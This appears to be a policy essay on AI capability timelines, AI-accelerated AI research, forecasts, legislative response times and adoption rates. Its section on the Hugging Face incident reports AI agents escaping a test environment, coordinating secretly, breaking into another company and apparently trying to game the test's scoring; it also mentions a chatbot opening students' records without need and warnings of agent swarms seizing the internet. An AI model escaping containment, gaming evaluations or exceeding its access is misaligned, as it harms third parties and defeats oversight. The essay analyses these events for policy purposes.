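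METR tried to fill some of these gaps in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

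Companies improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. Epoch AI has found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

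### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. If better models help researchers build the next models sooner, the doubling time will shrink.

The main evidence on how fast AI capability is growing comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview about 15 employees between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the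 acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

Earlier estimates were lower. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's later figure was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

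Anthropic's safety policy treats the twofold mark as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

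In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a twofold speed-up of the whole process implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. Call their growth rates c and m. If c stays fixed and the total has to double, m must rise to c + 2m, which is 2 + c/m times its old value. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times fits a case in which compute had contributed between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. She widens it to between 2 and 3, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
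2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied labour by somewhere between 4 and 9.
3. Faster work uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12 times, in informal polls. METR rightly treats those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

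The twofold figure is uncertain, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

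Outsiders can't settle the dispute, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important evidence. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

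Even if METR is right, a one-off doubling of speed would only cut 14 months to seven, or to more than seven if the four-month rate already includes some of the speed-up. Reaching superintelligence within a year would require the pace to keep rising, and we can't tell from a year's average whether it will.

### What AI does inside the companies

Naam thinks that the benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data OpenAI and Google have published about their own research, he estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google.

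A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work and on benchmarks both doubled every four months, real work would lag benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam argues that horizons on real work grow more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026, in which case the lag keeps getting longer.

The OpenAI data look better for AI at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones, so the task length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is faster than the slowest of METR's three rates. These are OpenAI's own estimates,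 and researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to only 25 per cent on those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. This fits what Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

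The benchmarks and the workplace data are probably both accurate about what they each measure. A company can get a large speed-up from assistants that fail often, as long as somebody notices the failures. But it can't hand over the whole process to them, which the fastest scenarios require.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field published by the think tank RAND in early 2026, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt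 the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

Of the main forecasters, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, expects the least time. As Naam describes it, the original chart in the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI completing software tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, later pushed his own dates back, but in November 2026 he wrote that the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). By intelligence explosion he means the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.

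A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on, was more tentative. According to the paper, some extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that an AI would pass specified tests for a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and meet a stricter standard in October 2032. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind had shortened from 50 years to five, even where the tests included robotics.

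The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80 per cent, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and would put the unconditional median later. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

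Forecasters would disagree much less if they all forecast the same thing, but some disagreement would remain. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They advise governments to plan for a range of dates and to agree in advance what would make them revise their plans. Such triggers include an AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

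### What people in the industry say

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one of the shortest estimates in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news site Common Dreams quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face in July but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He bases the timing on the accelerating pace of development. His forecast is about one kind of attack, and governments could still be able to restrain AI afterward.

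Amodei had reasons both to give this warning and to avoid it. When he wrote, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning about the power of AI advertises the company's product, and a slowdown that binds every company could protect those already ahead. But asking to slow down his own product also gives investors a reason to worry. By early December he had published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. His statements about time are therefore also part of a political campaign.

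Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, said that the danger could grow sharply in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. That phrase could cover a wide range of probabilities, and Mother Jones reports that most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

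These warnings are not independent of one another, because they come from a small circle of people who often rely on the same evidence. Much of that evidence comes from METR, which needs the companies' cooperation to do its work. People who see less urgency have interests too. For example, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, rejected the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

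### From a capability to a window

A one-month horizon at 50 per cent success measures how well an AI does on software tasks. None of these forecasts gives a date for the end of AI governance, and treating the horizon as a deadline would require explaining what governments could no longer do once an AI reached it.

The capabilities that matter most for the control window are doing AI research without people and causing or enabling a catastrophe. Time horizons are relevant to the first, but nobody has shown that AI will be able to do research without people once its time horizon reaches a month, or any other length. They are less relevant to the second, because a dangerous task may be short.

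If a one-month horizon did mark a catastrophically dangerous model, that model would arrive 10 to 24 months after May 2026. If open models kept trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months, anyone could have the capability 14 to 31 months after that date, unless governments intervened. Governments might still be able to stop the next large training run.

The rule-setting window closes as companies and other legislatures adopt the definitions in the first laws, not when AI reaches a particular level of capability. Common Dreams reported in September that Congress was unlikely to consider AI legislation before January 2027, although several bills had already been proposed. If one passes that year, its definitions could start becoming difficult to change well before anyone builds AGI. But faster progress might keep the window open longer, since lawmakers would have to revisit any threshold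 that better algorithms had made obsolete.

Attention windows depend on news and politics rather than on any level of capability. If an attention window opened every six months, a one-year control window would contain two, and a ten-year control window would contain twenty.

The ranges below are rough inferences from this evidence, and each end holds only under the assumption beside it.

| Window | Short end | Long end |
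|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weeks, if coverage fades before anyone has a proposal ready | Several months, if new incidents or inquiries keep the issue alive; it can reopen |
| Rule-setting | One to two years, if Congress passes a law in 2027 and others copy its definitions | Ten years or more, if Congress doesn't act or lawmakers keep having to rewrite the first rules |
| Control | About a year, if AI's speed-up of AI research compounds and governments add no new restraints | Decades, if AGI arrives around 2050 or later, narrower dangerous capabilities stay contained, and governments keep track of chips |

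## How long laws and public bodies take to respond

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

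Two American state laws have taken less time but cover much less. New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028.

The table converts these delays into doublings of METR's time horizon, using both the seven-month doubling time measured since 2019 and the doubling time of about four months measured since 2023. It assumes the Illinois audits start in January.

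| Law | Start | End | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | First high-risk duties, December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
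| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Remaining high-risk duties, August 2028 | 87 | 12.4 | 21.8 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passage, June 2025 | Entry into force, January 2027 | 19 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | First audits, 2028 | 18 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

For the AI Act, the right figures probably lie between the two columns. In the roughly three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about eight times, or once every four and a half months. Progress before 2023 was slower. The rows that end in 2027 or 2028 assume that the trend continues.

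AI may change a lot between the writing of a rule and the day it first applies to anyone. At these rates, the first auditors in Illinois will face models that can complete tasks 6 to 23 times as long as the best models could when the governor signed the law. Nobody could have tested the audit requirements on such models when the law was written.

The law won't necessarily be 6 or 23 times less useful. A duty to report incidents works in much the same way whatever a model can do, whereas a threshold set in training compute becomes outdated. Lawmakers also revise their bills before passing them. Negotiators added the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal. Those rules became enforceable 32 months after the political agreement of December 2023, compared with 63 months after the proposal.

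The rows for New York and Illinois also leave out the time it took to write the bills. It is fairer to compare the 40 months from the AI Act's entry into force to its first high-risk duties with the 18 months from signature to audits in Illinois. Some of that delay is deliberate, to give companies time to comply and authorities time to hire.

Even after a reporting duty takes effect, it may not cover the problem. The AI auditor Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a university chatbot that had started opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record of the problem. The AI Act's incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems wouldn't have applied even if it were already in force, because the chatbot wasn't high-risk and the near miss did no harm.

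Legislatures are sometimes much quicker. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the postponement was law by the following July. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, went from introduction to signature in under nine months in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It had a head start, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator a year earlier and then asked a group of experts for recommendations.

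### What European experts expected

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European specialists in mid-2024 whether regulation would keep up. They used a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to map disagreements rather than reach consensus, as an ordinary Delphi does. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second, and 12 both.

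In the first round, 18 of the 22 respondents (81 per cent) thought it likely or very likely that AI development over the next ten years would be "too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps". The other four were neutral.

The percentage makes the result look stronger than it is. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and two of the first-round respondents came from industry. The statement is also easy to agree with, because a few gaps at any point in ten years would make it true. The second round didn't repeat the question, so respondents couldn't revise their answers after seeing what others thought.

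The comments were more divided. One respondent said that "regulation always lags behind innovation" is an old argument and not universally true, since a law can set out what society expects of new technologies without naming them. Another observed that the AI Act took several years to draft and many people still considered it rushed and too early.

In the second round, 84 per cent of respondents rated enforcement resources as important for keeping the AI Act up to date, and 78 per cent said the same of updates through secondary legislation. A technology-neutral definition of AI, the usual way to future-proof a law, got 61 per cent. If they are right, the dates in the table matter less than whether the authorities have enough competent staff when their powers begin.

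### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. According to August, teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of it.

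Congress already had a relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop building or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

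By 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which Axios called a first for a prominent American politician (Axios, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The following week, senators demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). By October, Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

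This activity also had causes other than the break-in. In September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources close to the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

None of these bills or statements placed a duty on anyone. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia then signed an accord with President Trump. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that skipped an audit would not be breaking the law. In the Delphi panel, 80 per cent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry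 self-regulation. One respondent pointed to Britain, where developers had promised early access to models for testing and then hadn't provided it.

A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release.

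This agreement between governments may be valuable, but it gives companies no new duties. If a developer doesn't tell the US government about an incident, US officials may have nothing to pass on to China.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took the first compulsory federal step. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation the day after the accord. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged violations of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas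 OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The FTC's compulsory response took only about three months because the agency already had the power to demand documents. Those three months aren't a clean measure of how fast the FTC reacts to a shock, because the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, according to the Axios report *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. A demand for documents also doesn't make a model safer, and a case built on those documents could take years.

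### After the midterm elections

In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Both are short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate majority is also short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

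More than two dozen House members from both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why, and to advise Congress on what to do. As an informal group, it can't compel companies to cooperate, but it could help fill the gap left by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks and no longer exists. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* lists the board among several advisory bodies that have gone dormant or been dissolved by the government.

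Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Other Democrats promised investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists those promises. Democrats can back them with subpoenas once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

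By 4 December, almost five months after the break-in, Congress had imposed no new duties on frontier developers in response. AP found no clear consensus on what a law should contain. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones, and hadn't decided whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI.

### Slow institutions or missing votes

One reading of this record is that legislatures are too slow for the technology. If capability doubles every four months, it doubled about once while Congress was still comparing drafts. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. But a pause on that scale would probably need legislation of its own, which Congress would have to pass quickly to gain that time.

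A second reading is that governments act fast after a shock if a proposal is ready. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues this using the bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act and the cyber incident reporting law. The Hugging Face break-in counts against a strong version of that claim. The FRONTIER Act was already a month old at the time and addressed the right problem, but it still hadn't passed by December. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the solution existed but the political conditions didn't, because the Republicans who led both chambers had focused on supporting innovation.

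It may be too early to count this as a failure. The cyber incident reporting law came about fifteen months after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack. On the same schedule, a law responding to the Hugging Face break-in would arrive in October 2027. The benefits of preparation also came gradually in that case. The government took five years to carry out about 80 per cent of the recommendations from the commission whose work contributed to the law.

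The response to a scandal over AI chips was much quicker. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Meanwhile, lawmakers were trying to add parts of four existing chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions.

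The Commerce Department could act within weeks of the newspaper report because it already controlled chip exports and didn't have to wait for Congress. Lawmakers also had finished text and a bill they could add it to, which Congress passes every year. The response was slower if we count from the start of the government's investigation. Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025.

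The second reading therefore fits agencies that already have the necessary powers, because they can act within weeks or a few months of a shock, as the Commerce Department did. The first reading is closer to the truth when a new statute is needed. Even if a draft already exists, a bill may take a year or more to become law, and the duties it creates may start 18 months after that.

More drafts wouldn't necessarily have helped in July. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay whose author runs an advocacy think tank, cites three conditions that the activist Holly Elmore sets for a warning shot to change minds. People must already have believed that such an event would show AI is dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point to an obvious next step. The break-in fell short on the last condition, because members of Congress took it as a reason for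 audits, liability, a kill switch or a ban, and each of these had its own bill or supporters.

### How many members of Congress discuss losing control of AI

The same essay reports that 40 current members of Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. A note added later gives 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). The figures come from a tracker run by AIPN, apparently the AI Policy Network, which Legis1 describes as doing federal advocacy on AGI. The essay's author advises readers to discount its claims because he has a stake in this kind of work.

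According to the essay, the number has grown from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. These claims are inconsistent. Growing from five members to 40 in about 40 months takes three doublings, or one every 13 months. If the number had started at five and doubled every 5.5 months, it would now be more than 700, and Congress has only 535 members. The faster rate could describe only part of the period.

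The difference affects whether political will could build in time. Growing from 40 members to 268, a majority, would take 2.7 doublings, which is 15 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because the members who were easiest to interest probably spoke first and the election has since replaced many of the members counted.

Discussing AGI is also a low bar. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its machines as a rogue AI army that had escaped human control. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans (U.S. Congress, 2025, official transcript). A speech like that would presumably count as discussing AGI, but a member who fears losing a race to China may well vote against anything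 that slows American companies.

A stricter count in *What Washington Says About AGI* finds fewer members of Congress who take AGI seriously, roughly 20, with no obvious split between left and right. Some, such as the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned only about the race with China. The author used one language model to search for members' public statements and another to score them, and warns that politicians often change their views.

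*What Washington Says About AGI* found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, so the low number is partly due to members' silence. About three members push for safety even when it hurts them politically, according to the essay on political will.

A law can still pass even if most legislators don't worry about AGI. They can support incident reporting because they fear hackers, or audits because their voters distrust technology companies. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs for data centres, about two months after its introduction. Most of those 73 senators have probably never publicly discussed losing control of AI, but rising electricity bills gave them enough reason to advance the bill.

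## Whether slow adoption of AI leaves more time

A law that takes seven years to write and apply can still arrive in time if the changes it addresses take several decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society at about that pace. They think it could matter as much as electricity or the internet and spread just as gradually.

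"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and argues that this requires no drastic policy. The paper presents its scenario as the median outcome, attaches no probabilities to it, and leaves out military AI.

### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, social norms and laws to change. In a slide deck also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a programming example in which the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and at the diffusion stage software becomes extremely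 personalised.

Benchmarks and time horizons measure capability speed, which is how fast AI models improve. Diffusion speed is how fast people and organisations change what they do with those models. The case for a long window is that diffusion is much slower than capability improvement, and that most of AI's effects depend on diffusion.

AI products take time to develop because mistakes outside the laboratory have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, which then improved the cars. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a product may have to repeat this loop in each industry or even each company.

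Buyers are cautious too, especially where errors can hurt someone. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

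Sometimes an AI system that works costs more than it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system to do this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. Across the American economy, only 23 per cent of the wages paid for such visual tasks went to work that was worth automating.

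The last stage of adoption, reorganizing work around the new technology, takes longest. Electric motors were widely available in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. Steam-powered factories had one engine that drove every machine through a central shaft and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which achieved little. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the order of the work.

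If AI follows this pattern, institutions will have time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so regulators can respond sector by sector as new uses appear. For example, after the 2010 stock market Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. The EU's AI Act takes seven years from proposal to final duties, so forty years would be enough time to repeat that process five times.

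Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI's effects to come slowly. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again predicted that they would take decades rather than months or years. In November 2026, he and Kapoor announced a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. They also want evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development.

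### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. Firms had predicted this fairly well. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that just under 22 per cent said in December that they were likely to use AI within six months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) also discuss the survey.

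Over the same eight months, METR's time horizon would have quadrupled if it doubled every four months, while the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow at a constant rate. Here the odds rose by a factor of 1.28 in eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029 and nine tenths by about 2035. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate was still 17.5 per cent in February, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one small task.

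Workers are ahead of their firms in adopting AI. Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin describe surveys of workers and firms in Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026). In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work, compared with 32 per cent across six European countries, where the figure ranged from 25 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain.

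The same chatbots are sold in Rome and Chicago, so AI capability can't explain this gap in adoption. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms account for a third to a half of it. Most of the rest seems to depend on how firms are run, including whether managers encourage workers to use AI and give them the tools. This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations set the pace of adoption.

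AI adoption figures are higher for workers than for firms partly because firm figures count a bakery and a company with 50,000 staff equally, and large firms adopt sooner. In 2018, fewer than 6 per cent of American firms regularly used AI, but weighting firms by employment raised the share to 18 per cent. Employees can also start using a chatbot before their firm has chosen a supplier, checked the legal risks and connected its data.

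Estimates of adoption also depend on how surveys word the question. In the surveys Bick and Blandin used, only 7 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, cited by Brookings (2026), about 70 per cent of firms "actively use AI".

Consumer use grows fastest because anyone can try a free product in a minute and then counts as a user. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Bick and Blandin found that people who use AI at work now spend a little over three hours a week on it and save almost two hours. If that average holds for Americans on a 40-hour week, AI is involved in about 3 per cent of all working hours and saves about 2 per cent. More people use AI at work than the firm figures suggest, but most of them use it lightly.

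Effects on productivity come last. About 90 per cent of the firms in the executive survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Bick and Blandin found no effect on total employment either, though they think that young workers in exposed jobs may have more trouble finding work. But in industries where adoption was ten percentage points higher, productivity had grown by 2 to 5 points more since 2022. Other differences between industries may explain this correlation. The findings may also be compatible, because an executive could easily overlook a 2 per cent saving in time, particularly if staff spend that time on something else.

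Large companies show the same pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Developers can write code much faster, but somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it.

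These figures fit both the slow view and the early part of a boom. Firms record much of their spending on AI and retraining as costs straight away, but see the benefits only after they have reorganised. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity can fall before it rises. So we can't tell from a weak result in 2026 whether the rise will start in two years or twenty.

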